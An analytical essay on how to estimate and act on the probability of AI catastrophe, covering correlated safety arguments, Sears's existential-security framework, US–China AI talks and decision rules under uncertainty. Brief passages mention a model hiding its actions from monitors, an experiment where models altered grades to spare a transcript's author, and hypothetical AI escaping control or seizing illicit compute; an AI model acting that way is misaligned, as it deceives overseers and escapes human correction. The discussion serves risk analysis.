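A second safety argument can make a hidden flaw in the first much less important. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when no argument holds, adding the second argument lowers the remaining risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. But if both arguments depend on an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false, the remaining risk is at least 1 in 200,000.

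Arguments for an AI model's safety can share a weakness, just as the hospital generators shared a fuel tank. A company might test a model, monitor its actions and read its written reasoning, and count these as three arguments for safety. All three could fail if the model has learned to hide what it is doing. Keeping the model on a computer with no outside connection relies on different assumptions, so it would add more independent support than another set of tests.

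Independent arguments can also support a high estimate. If two independent arguments each imply a 50% risk of AI catastrophe, and each is 60% likely to be sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is sound. Assuming the risk is 1% if neither is sound, the overall estimate is 42%, up from 30% with only one argument. A second book that repeats the first argument would leave the estimate at 30%.

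When experts have little time, Sandberg recommends working back from the disaster, as in a fault tree. An argument that covers ten risks can reduce the total risk more than an argument that covers one, even if the broader argument is only half as likely to be right. For AI, an analyst might ask what any system would need to stay out of human control for a year. If it would always need a large data centre, inspecting data centres would help against many routes to catastrophe, including some that nobody has described.

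### The case for "non-canonical" probabilities

All these corrections require somebody to judge how likely an argument is to be sound. According to the 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, present evidence cannot settle this for AI, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at a similar figure from the available evidence. Its first argument runs as follows:

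1. Rival frameworks describe AI in different concepts, so a theory that is simple in one can be complicated in another.
2. Simpler theories deserve higher prior probabilities.
3. Before any catastrophe, the rival theories predict the same events.
4. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays near 1.
5. The final estimate depends on the framework someone started with.

The essay illustrates the first step with two contrasting analogies. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares advanced AI to an incoming asteroid, while Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The second step relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. As *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the method considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program L bits long a weight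 of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because the number of programs is infinite.

Small differences in the length of a theory can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose one theory gives AI a 50% chance of causing catastrophe and its rival gives it a 1% chance. The first theory is three bits shorter than its rival in one framework and three bits longer in another. The odds favor the first theory 8 to 1 in one framework, for an overall risk of about 45%, and favor its rival 8 to 1 in the other, for a risk of about 6%. Adding moderate theories won't necessarily bring the estimates closer together, because changing the framework can change the weights of whole groups of theories. The length of a translation between frameworks limits the gap, so the author doesn't conclude that any number is as good as another.

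The fourth step follows from the third. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) makes the same point, that evidence cannot change the ranking of hypotheses that all entail it.

The third step is the weak one, because the essay's author assumes it. The author claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. But if one theory gives a catastrophe a 1% chance every year and another gives it almost none, a thousand safe years would have a probability of only about 1 in 23,000 under the first theory. Anyone who saw that many safe years should abandon that theory. Four safe years would have a probability of 96% under the same theory, so the claim is nearly right for the short record that exists.

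### Meteors and mechanisms

One commenter on the essay asked readers to imagine aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit, who see one the size of the Moon heading for them. Even so, they could use physics to predict their extinction. The commenter argued that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics bear on AI in the same way, and that an ideal reasoner could learn enough from them to outweigh any prior.

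The essay's author agreed about the meteor, because the aliens know how meteors work even though the event is new to them. In the AI debate, people disagree about the mechanism. The commenter had also suggested that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence. The author replied that unlimited computing power doesn't provide the missing data about which rules the simulation should follow.

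The author is right that a new event with a familiar mechanism is much easier to predict than one with a disputed mechanism, and the reply about simulations is convincing. But as the commenter points out, theories of AI catastrophe contain claims that people can test today, such as how training shapes a system's goals and whether monitors catch deception.

The essay also answers this by arguing that theories are modular, so each side can adopt whatever explains the latest results, and then both fit the past equally well. However, each repair makes a theory longer, which lowers its weight under the essay's own rule. A theory that predicted a result should gain weight relative to one whose supporters had to add an explanation afterwards. The essay gives a good reason to expect slow agreement, but it doesn't prove that evidence can't bring the sides together.

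### Confirming a permanent loss

The essay's second argument is about how to define the event. A loss of humanity's prospects is permanent if, after some date, recovery never happens. No finite stretch of history can confirm this, because people might still overthrow an oppressive regime after a thousand years. A computer simulation also has to stop at some point, so it will misclassify some futures. The author concludes that a simple definition includes some futures it shouldn't, while a more exact one depends on choices that data and calculation can't settle.

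This makes it hard to check a forecast of permanent disempowerment. But an event can have a clear probability even if nobody could confirm it. Suppose you choose at random between a fair coin and a coin with two heads, then toss it forever. No finite run of heads proves that every later toss will be heads, but the probability that tails eventually stops appearing is exactly 50%.

The essay also proves that a simulation's classification errors have a minimum rate. But this minimum halves with every extra bit in the definition, and for a definition of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, it is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The actual error rate could be much larger, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

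The problem hardly affects human extinction, which is final for all practical purposes. For other outcomes, analysts can replace "permanent" with a fixed period, such as the million years used in the adversarial collaboration. They could instead use Greaves's expected-value definition, which judges an event by how much it lowers humanity's prospects, without waiting to see whether humanity recovers. They would still have to estimate the chance of recovery, and supporters of rival theories would disagree about that.

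The author told the commenter that even a perfect prediction of where every atom will be does not determine whether the result counts as "doom". That is true, but people can address this by listing the outcomes they count as doom.

### Evidence that separates the theories

The table shows how findings with different likelihood ratios change two people's estimates of the probability that very capable AI systems will resist human control. One person starts at 10% and the other at 1%. The findings are independent of each other.

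| Starting probability | Findings with a ratio of 1 | One finding with a ratio of 10 | Two such findings | Four such findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |

The two people would nearly agree after four strong findings, but no number of findings with a ratio of 1 would bring them any closer.

One observable disagreement is about the pace of change. Supporters of two well-known forecasts, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, set out their views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of *AI 2027* expect progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI systems automate AI research, while supporters of *AI as Normal Technology* expect gradual improvement from year to year. *Lab vs. Life* traces this disagreement to different mechanisms. In *AI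 2027*, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while in *AI as Normal Technology*, researchers keep needing feedback from real-world use.

If AI systems did most AI research and progress still didn't speed up, that would count against *AI 2027*. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has said he would change his own assessment significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could still argue about whether a particular assistant was general enough. Like the forecasters' questions about mathematics scores, these tests mostly concern the speed of AI progress and not its dangers.

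The alarming theory also makes claims about goals. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doesn't provide the evidence its title calls for. They published this on the website of Mechanize, their AI company, so they have an interest in the answer. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objects to counting only empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments can help someone choose a prior, but they are unlikely to persuade people who reject the theory's assumptions.

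*Book Review*, a sceptical review of the same book, identifies a more specific claim to test. Its main objection is that the book never shows that a capable AI system must come to want things. The reviewer later added that an Anthropic experiment suggests AI systems may be starting to do so. AI models graded transcripts after being told which judgement would get the transcript's author "punished". They gave positive judgements about 74% of the time when a negative judgement would bring the punishment, but only 3% of the time when a positive one would.

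This is strong evidence against the view that models ignore such consequences. But a sceptic who thinks models imitate people could have predicted the same result, because many people would also change a grade to spare someone. A better test would be one where the two theories predict different results, such as checking whether a model keeps protecting the author after its developers have trained it to stop.

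People also disagree about how society will respond. In one of the essay's examples, a new model discovers many unknown security flaws. One side takes this as a sign that AI is outrunning human control, and the other as a warning that will lead to better regulation. The author infers that such evidence could push the two sides further apart. But people can test the second reading by seeing whether effective rules follow. *My p(doom) is 17.42, here's why* reports that the recent incidents have drawn a flurry of interest from AI companies and officials, though its author thinks it is too early to say whether this will fix the problem. The incidents do count against the theory that AI would give no warning before a catastrophe.

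A striking result may have little effect on the estimate of overall risk, because there are several ways to avoid a catastrophe. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) argues that these face different challenges. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance and gives 30% to each of three reasons it might not happen: AI progress stalls, AI systems turn out to have safe goals, or people catch the dangerous ones in time. An experiment then finds systems with unsafe goals. This result is equally likely if a catastrophe is coming, if progress will stall, or if people will catch the dangerous systems, but only a tenth as likely if AI systems have safe goals. The probability of being saved by safe goals falls from 30% to 4%, but the probability of catastrophe rises only to 14%. Raising it to 53% would take equally strong findings against the other two reasons.

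The essay's remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on an event that must come before a catastrophe, and on how it should change their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system that acquires $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose supporters of the alarming theory give this a 40% chance within five years, and their opponents give it 2%. If it happens, someone who began with 10% for the alarming theory should raise that to 69%. If it doesn't, they should lower it to about 6%. But companies will try to prevent such an event, so five years without one could be the result of good security, and the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to allow for that.

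## Sears on existential threats as a matter of security

Governments and companies will react to signs of danger from AI, and their reactions will change the risk. The political scientist Nathan Sears mainly studied these reactions. In *Existential Security* (2020), he argues that governments should treat threats to humanity's survival as a matter of security, and proposes a framework for doing so.

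Sears's framework covers "anthropogenic existential threats", which originate in human agency and could cause anything from civilisational collapse to extinction. This excludes asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by Belfield (2023) written after Sears's death that year, lists nuclear weapons, biological weapons (especially engineered pandemics), environmental dangers such as climate change, and emerging technologies such as artificial general intelligence. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023) describe his subject as ranging from nuclear war to engineered pathogens to "unaligned" AI. The framework therefore groups AI with nuclear war, although a nuclear war would use weapons that already exist, while most scenarios for an AI catastrophe involve systems more capable than today's.

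This category doesn't quite match existential catastrophe. It includes a collapse from which the survivors later recover, which would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. It also seems to leave out a gradual loss of control to AI in which the economy keeps running, because that involves neither collapse nor extinction.

An AI-generated abstract of Sears's article lists the parts of the framework. The last column adds examples for AI.

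| Part of the framework | Sears's answer | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | Humankind | People in every country, including those with no AI industry |
| Core value | Humanity's survival | Avoiding extinction matters more than building the best system first |
| Main dangers | Existential threats that people create | A system that escapes human control |
| Means of protection | Comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience | Agreed limits on training, and power grids that people can run by hand |
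| Who acts | States and global political institutions | The United States, China and an international inspectorate |
| Time frame | Several generations | Rules that outlast the governments that sign them |

### Why national and human security fall short

National security protects a state, and human security protects individual people from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears thinks that both have serious limitations when a threat could destroy civilisation, and that the national security approach could make the threat worse.

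Human security covers extinction in principle, since extinction kills every individual. But a government that sets priorities by the harm people suffer today will probably put hunger ahead of extinction risk. Such a government also has little reason to count people who haven't been born.

A race between two countries shows the trouble with national security most clearly. Suppose two rivals are each about to finish a very powerful AI system, and an accident with either system would destroy both countries. Each system has a 5% chance of such an accident, or 1% if it is tested for six more months. If both countries test, the total risk is about 2%. If only one tests, the other gains a lead and the total risk rises to about 6%. If neither tests, the total risk is about 10%.

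A defence minister who mainly fears the rival country will want to skip the tests, and so will the rival's minister. The risk, including the risk to their own countries, is then five times what it could have been. Someone whose aim was to protect humankind would look first at the total risk, and would want both countries to agree to test.

### Two different questions

Sears asks whether something could destroy what we must protect, and what would protect it, whereas a risk assessor asks how probable a catastrophe is. The abstract of his article mentions no procedure for estimating probabilities, and *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023), which discusses the framework closely, describes none.

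Sears asks which threats are existential, which is much easier to agree on than how likely they are. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI all qualify, while a chatbot that gives bad medical advice does not. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance and someone who gives it 20% can both accept that AI is an existential threat.

But the list only identifies hazards, in Kaplan and Garrick's terms, and can't rank them. Suppose a government can fund only one of three programmes, which would halve the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. If the risks this century are 1%, 0.1% and 10% respectively, the AI programme reduces risk ten times as much as the nuclear one. If the AI risk is instead 0.1%, the nuclear programme reduces risk ten times as much as the AI one. All three threats meet Sears's test in both cases.

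Even the word "could" involves an unstated judgement about probability. Taken literally, it would also put the particle colliders that worried critics on the list. Leaving them off means deciding that the danger is too improbable to matter.

The other half of the question, about protection, is more useful in practice. Food stores could save lives after a nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI attack on farming and transport, so a government could justify them without knowing which is most likely. But restraint has to be designed for each threat. Inspectors can count missiles, but a laboratory that makes a dangerous pathogen may look like one that makes vaccines, and anyone with a copy of an AI model can move it to another country in minutes.

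### Why great powers fail to act together

Sears later asked which states have the material capacity to destroy humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and concluded that only the United States, Russia and China did. He thought this capacity should define a great power.

Sears's dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, examines why great powers so often fail to deal with dangers they all face. It builds on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders turn an issue into a security matter. Leaders claim that something people value faces a threat to its existence, and if their audience accepts the claim, they can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Macrosecuritisation means doing this for something much larger than a state, such as humanity.

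Sears studied attempts to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI since 2014. He found that the great powers can take extraordinary action when they see a danger as a threat to humanity, but fail to do so when they fear each other more than the danger. Which view wins depends on how stable the balance of power is, the power and interests of the domestic groups that promote each view, and what leaders believe about the threat.

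The atomic case shows how this can happen. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority was in control, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each country's demand protected it if the other cheated. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

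Belfield questions how Sears classified some cases. Sears counts nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as examples of great-power agreement, and international control of atomic energy, climate change, nuclear prohibition, AI and biodiversity loss as failures. But the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. If biological weapons count as a failure, the successes fall from three in eight to two. With so few cases, all of them different, nobody could derive a reliable probability that states will cooperate on AI.

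The theory could also become circular. If "consensus" just means that the powers agreed to act, it can't explain why they did. The three conditions are more useful because researchers can assess them before they know the outcome.

### Probabilities that depend on rivals

Sears's work gives a strong reason to distrust a single fixed probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 10% if the United States and China race to build the most powerful systems, and 2% if they restrain each other. Then:

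P(catastrophe) = P(race) × 10% + P(restraint) × 2%

A forecaster who thinks there is a 75% chance of a race will report a risk of 8%. If both governments take this figure as a warning and the chance of a race falls to 25%, the risk falls to 4%. But they might instead conclude that anything so dangerous must be a decisive weapon, and that the other side must not get it first. If that raises the chance of a race to 95%, the risk rises to 9.6%. Beard and colleagues noted that people may work harder to prevent a threat they take seriously, but between rivals a warning can also have the opposite effect.

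The forecaster could avoid much of this problem by publishing the 10% and the 2% separately. A president deciding whether to race has little use for the 8%, because the forecaster calculated it by treating the president's own decision as a matter of chance. Comparing the 10% with the 2% shows what the decision might change, although the other government still has to respond.

### The US–China dialogue

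Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the U.S. and China had just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. A day later, after Trump met President Xi at the White House, the U.S. announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China's State Council said in November.

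On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the plans. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

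Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The countries also still had to settle the details of the incident channel, the Brazilian magazine Veja reported on the day of the summit in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

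These measures could reduce some risks. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese power stations, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident, though it wouldn't stop the agents. The military agreement is weaker than it sounds, because an officer who approves a strike within seconds on a machine's advice still counts as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

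Both views that Sears described appear in the governments' statements. Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Bessent accepted that the risks are shared. But he also argued, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

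Sears's theory predicts roughly this result. Rivals agree on hotlines and general statements, which require little of them, and avoid limits on their most capable systems. But governments that reach serious agreements often start with easy steps too, so these events are only weak evidence for the theory. If the two countries agreed to inspect each other's largest AI data centres while the chip dispute continued, that would be much stronger evidence against it.

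### Who acts in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry credit Sears with starting a necessary discussion, but they worry about what governments could do with his framework. Their first concern is that a policy for "humanity" can hide large differences in how much people contribute to extreme risks and how badly they would suffer from them. Whoever defines humanity's interest can also present their own as humanity's. Hobson and Corry warn that existential security could become "the practices of a global security elite" within existing international hierarchies.

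They also distinguish a threat from a risk. A threat implies a fairly direct path to harm, like an army at the border, while a risk may be only a condition that makes future harm possible. Emergency powers against an invading army can end when the army leaves, but powers against everything that might one day make a catastrophe possible could last forever and cover almost anything. As an example of where this leads, they cite Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis," in which he considers surveillance of the whole planet.

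Hobson and Corry's last objection is that the language of security developed around sovereign states and their enemies. Sears thought the logic of protecting something from threats to its survival stays the same whatever that thing is. They doubt this, and fear that applying the same logic to the planet would bring in the habits of national security, or even the idea of a global state.

Sears's test doesn't include a probability, which makes these objections harder to answer. Suppose a government proposes to monitor every powerful computer in the world. If it estimates that this would cut the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05%, people can argue about whether the gain is worth the loss of freedom. If it says only that AI could destroy humanity, critics can't tell how much intrusion the danger would justify.

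In Sears's defence, he saw part of the problem himself. Belfield quotes him admitting that his work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and asking for "a truly global discussion". His framework also relies on mutual restraint, which would fall most heavily on the states able to do the most damage. Inspecting the largest data centres in the United States and China, for example, would constrain the two leading AI powers but hardly affect anyone in Bolivia. In a policy brief on "humanity's security", the Toda Peace Institute (2021) calls for preventive action by all countries, which would give weaker states a role too.

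This is a good answer to the charge that existential security must mean control by the powerful, but it doesn't show that powerful states would use the idea this way. For example, American chip controls restrict China and leave American laboratories free to continue developing AI, yet Bessent defends the American lead partly as protection against danger.

### The nuclear case

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, applies the idea to nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an attack by threatening a retaliation that could destroy both sides. Lewis-Jones argues that states which rely on it are gambling with their own survival as well as humanity's. He cites a war game about a conflict over Taiwan, which researchers ran 15 times. Three of the games ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. (This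 doesn't mean that such a war would have a 20% chance of ending that way, because the players' own lives were not at stake.)

He uses the concept of ontological security, a state's need for a stable idea of what it is, to explain why deterrence persists. A country that sees itself as a nuclear power may keep its weapons even if they make it less safe. NATO, for example, says it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. Lewis-Jones wants the great powers to disarm and move to "common security", in which they seek safety with their rivals rather than against them.

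The obvious objection is that deterrence may have prevented wars. Suppose that with deterrence, the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, and half of such wars would become nuclear, so the risk of nuclear war is 10%. Without nuclear arsenals, war might be three times as likely. If states rebuilt and used the weapons in one war out of ten, the risk of nuclear war would be 6%, and disarmament would be safer. If they did so in three out of ten, the risk would be 18%, which is higher than with deterrence. We can't determine which of these figures is closer to the truth just from knowing that nuclear war could destroy humanity, so the framework needs the probability estimates that Sears left out.

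Lewis-Jones also insists that existential security will fail unless states come to see it as part of their national interest. A defender of Sears can accept this, since no state survives the extinction of humanity. In the example of the two AI systems, both countries would be safer if both tested, and each could see this without caring about the other's people. National identity may be the harder problem. Trump says that the United States is proud to lead the world in superintelligence, and if leadership has become part of how the country sees itself, evidence of danger may not be enough to restrain it. Lewis-Jones thinks that great powers would accept a new nuclear order more readily if they could keep their standing in it, and the same may be true of an agreement on AI.

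## Deciding without an agreed probability

A government can sometimes make a good decision about AI without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Seth Baum writes in a summary for GCRI, his research institute, that quantifying a risk arguably matters only when the number affects a decision. If a measure reduces the risk and has no downside, it is worth taking whether the risk is 10% or one in a million. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2019) gives the example of turning off the light when you leave a room. This slightly reduces global warming and saves money, so you can decide to do it without a decision analysis.

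Probability estimates matter more when a measure is expensive, or when it lowers one catastrophic risk and raises another. Nuclear power can replace fossil fuels, but it can also help a country get nuclear weapons. Similarly, restricting AI might prevent a loss of control, but it could also deprive people of technology that would protect them from other disasters.

### The break-even probability

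Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure costs c and would remove a share r of the expected loss. The measure is worth its cost if:

p > c / (rL)

If L is 1,000 and r is 0.1, a measure that costs 1 is worth taking only if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%. A sceptic who puts it at 0.1% would reject the measure, and a worried expert who puts it at 20% would accept it. But if the measure costs 0.05, the break-even probability is only 0.05%, so both would accept it. They could therefore agree to make companies report serious incidents, for example, while disagreeing about a strict limit on training.

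People who seem to disagree about p, the probability of catastrophe, may really disagree about r, the fraction of the expected loss that a measure would remove. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 5%, the measure costs 1, and a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 in the same units. If the measure removes a tenth of the expected loss, the break-even probability is 1% and the measure is worth taking. If it removes only a hundredth, the break-even probability is 10% and the measure is not worth taking.

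A measure can also backfire. Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a fifth and a 40% chance of raising it by 15%, perhaps because less careful developers take the lead. On average it cuts the risk by 6%, and the break-even probability is 1.7%. If those probabilities are swapped, the restriction slightly raises the risk on average, and no value of p could justify it.

### The case against using extinction probabilities

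Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on any published probability of extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, but they think a government that limits people's freedom has to explain why, and that a forecaster's intuition is not a good enough explanation.

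Inductive estimates come from past cases, so they depend on which cases are chosen for comparison (the reference class). Narayanan and Kapoor accept that insurers also have to make this choice, but say it might change a driver's estimated accident risk by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

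Deductive estimates come from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Asteroid researchers can similarly extrapolate from thousands of small impacts, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will progress and how governments will respond.

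That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record does little to show that a forecaster's estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities of their questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

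Those figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So a tournament could show whether forecasters generally overestimate the probability of rare events, but not whether that habit extends to AI.

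Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to work on it, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. They infer from this penalty that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range, but they partly misunderstand what the number is for. Someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be right should report the average, 3.7%, which is well above the middle figure. The average is also the correct number for the break-even formula, because the expected loss depends on it.

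### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, points out that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. Englander agrees, but thinks the policies should also help if the risk is high.

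Another reply is that a government acts on a probability even if it refuses to state one. If it accepts that r is 0.1 and L is 1,000, and rejects the measure that costs 1, it is behaving as if the risk were below 1%. This is a good reply, but rejecting the measure doesn't show that the government believes the risk is that low. It might think the risk is 20% but doubt that the measure would work, or it might think it has no right to impose the measure.

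Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that leaving a probability unstated at least avoids making it look scientific. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who presented her 15% estimate of AI doom as techno-optimism, although they would reserve that label for figures about a thousand times lower. If an expert's fear is expressed as a number and officials turn it back into a vague feeling, the number adds nothing. But a government could publish its break-even probability and say only whether the risk is likely to be above or below it. Critics could then challenge its reasoning without anyone pretending to know whether the risk is 0.3% or 0.4%.

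A reader of the essay also objected that policymakers need to know what a measure would change. For an asteroid, they can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable so they can sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI policy. But a government can still compare one policy with another, as in the example of racing and restraint.

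### Five ways to choose

Several decision rules require less information about probability. Suppose a government can carry on as before, require safety tests or impose a long pause. It doesn't know which of three situations it faces: AI would be safe anyway, AI is heading for a catastrophe, or another disaster is coming, such as a pandemic, that advanced AI would help prevent. The table shows invented losses. An option's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss available in the same situation.

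| Option | AI would be safe anyway | AI is heading for catastrophe | Another disaster is coming | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Safety tests | 5 | 700 | 150 | 700 | 400 |
| Long pause | 60 | 300 | 650 | 650 | 550 |

To minimise the expected loss, the government has to assign a probability to every situation. Suppose it assigns 1% to another disaster. If it assigns 0.1% to AI catastrophe, it should carry on, with an expected loss of 2. At 5% it should require tests, and at 20% it should pause. This rule uses all the available information, but it gives bad answers if the probabilities are badly wrong. It can also let one tiny probability dominate the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it rational to believe in God.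 Someone who treats extinction as an unlimited loss would have to put preventing it above everything else, however unlikely it was. *Democratising Risk* also calls expected-value approaches hard to justify under this much uncertainty.

Maximin means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, so it needs no probabilities. Here the government would pause, because pausing has the smallest maximum loss, 650. It would pause even if it knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was one in a billion. The choice also depends on what counts as a case. The 700 and the 300 are averages, because tests or a pause might or might not prevent the catastrophe. If the measure fails, the loss is 1,000 plus the cost of the measure, for a total of 1,005 with tests or 1,060 with a pause. If the government compared these final outcomes instead, carrying on would have the least bad worst case, and a government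 using maximin would do nothing about AI.

Under minimax regret, the government picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It would require tests, because tests would never do more than 400 worse than the best option. But this rule can give inconsistent answers when the list of options changes. Suppose someone proposes a permanent ban, with losses of 500, 50 and 900 in the three situations. The largest regret for tests rises to 650, because the ban would do much better if AI is heading for catastrophe. The pause now has the smallest maximum regret, at 550, compared with 800 for the ban. Adding the ban would therefore make the government switch from tests to a pause, even though it rejects the ban.

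Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, nobody should go ahead with something that could cause a catastrophe until they have shown that it is safe. A plausible route to disaster is enough to rule out continuing. But a pause in AI development could leave people without protection in a pandemic, so a government that applied the principle to every option would have to forbid the pause as well. Under a weaker version, a lack of certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures. This avoids the contradiction, but the government then has to decide which measures are cost-effective.

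Analysts using robust decision-making, which Lempert and his colleagues at RAND helped develop, start from the options and look for the assumptions that would make each one fail. They run many combinations of assumptions and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them. In the example, they might try every probability of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 20%. Across that range, the expected loss from tests is never more than 32 above the best option's, compared with 87 for carrying on and 64 for the pause. Tests are therefore a reasonable choice for a government whose advisers can't agree on the probability. However, somebody has to choose the range and decide what is acceptable. If the true probability were 60%, outside that range, tests would have an expected loss 214 higher than a pause.

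Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to emergency planning in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They criticise governments for preparing mainly for the most likely disasters. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't anticipate a disease like COVID-19 that people could spread without symptoms. The researchers instead take a wide variety of AI scenarios, such as a model copying itself to rented computers, and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each.

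In their pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. This suggests that governments could start preparing before they agree on how likely a disaster is or how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis, which ranked containing an AI system already in use first. The evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and used no outside raters. It also deliberately weighted all scenarios equally, so a very unlikely scenario counted as much as a likely one.

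### How large the loss is

The break-even probability depends on L as much as on p, and some writers make L enormous by counting everyone who might ever live. Nick Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a population of a billion for another billion years, or about 10¹⁶ lives. He concluded that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives.

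In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that such calculations overstate the value of reducing the risk, often by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century would have to be no more than about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Bostrom's reduction therefore requires cutting the risk in every century by a factor of about 100,000, and people alive today have little control over most of those centuries.

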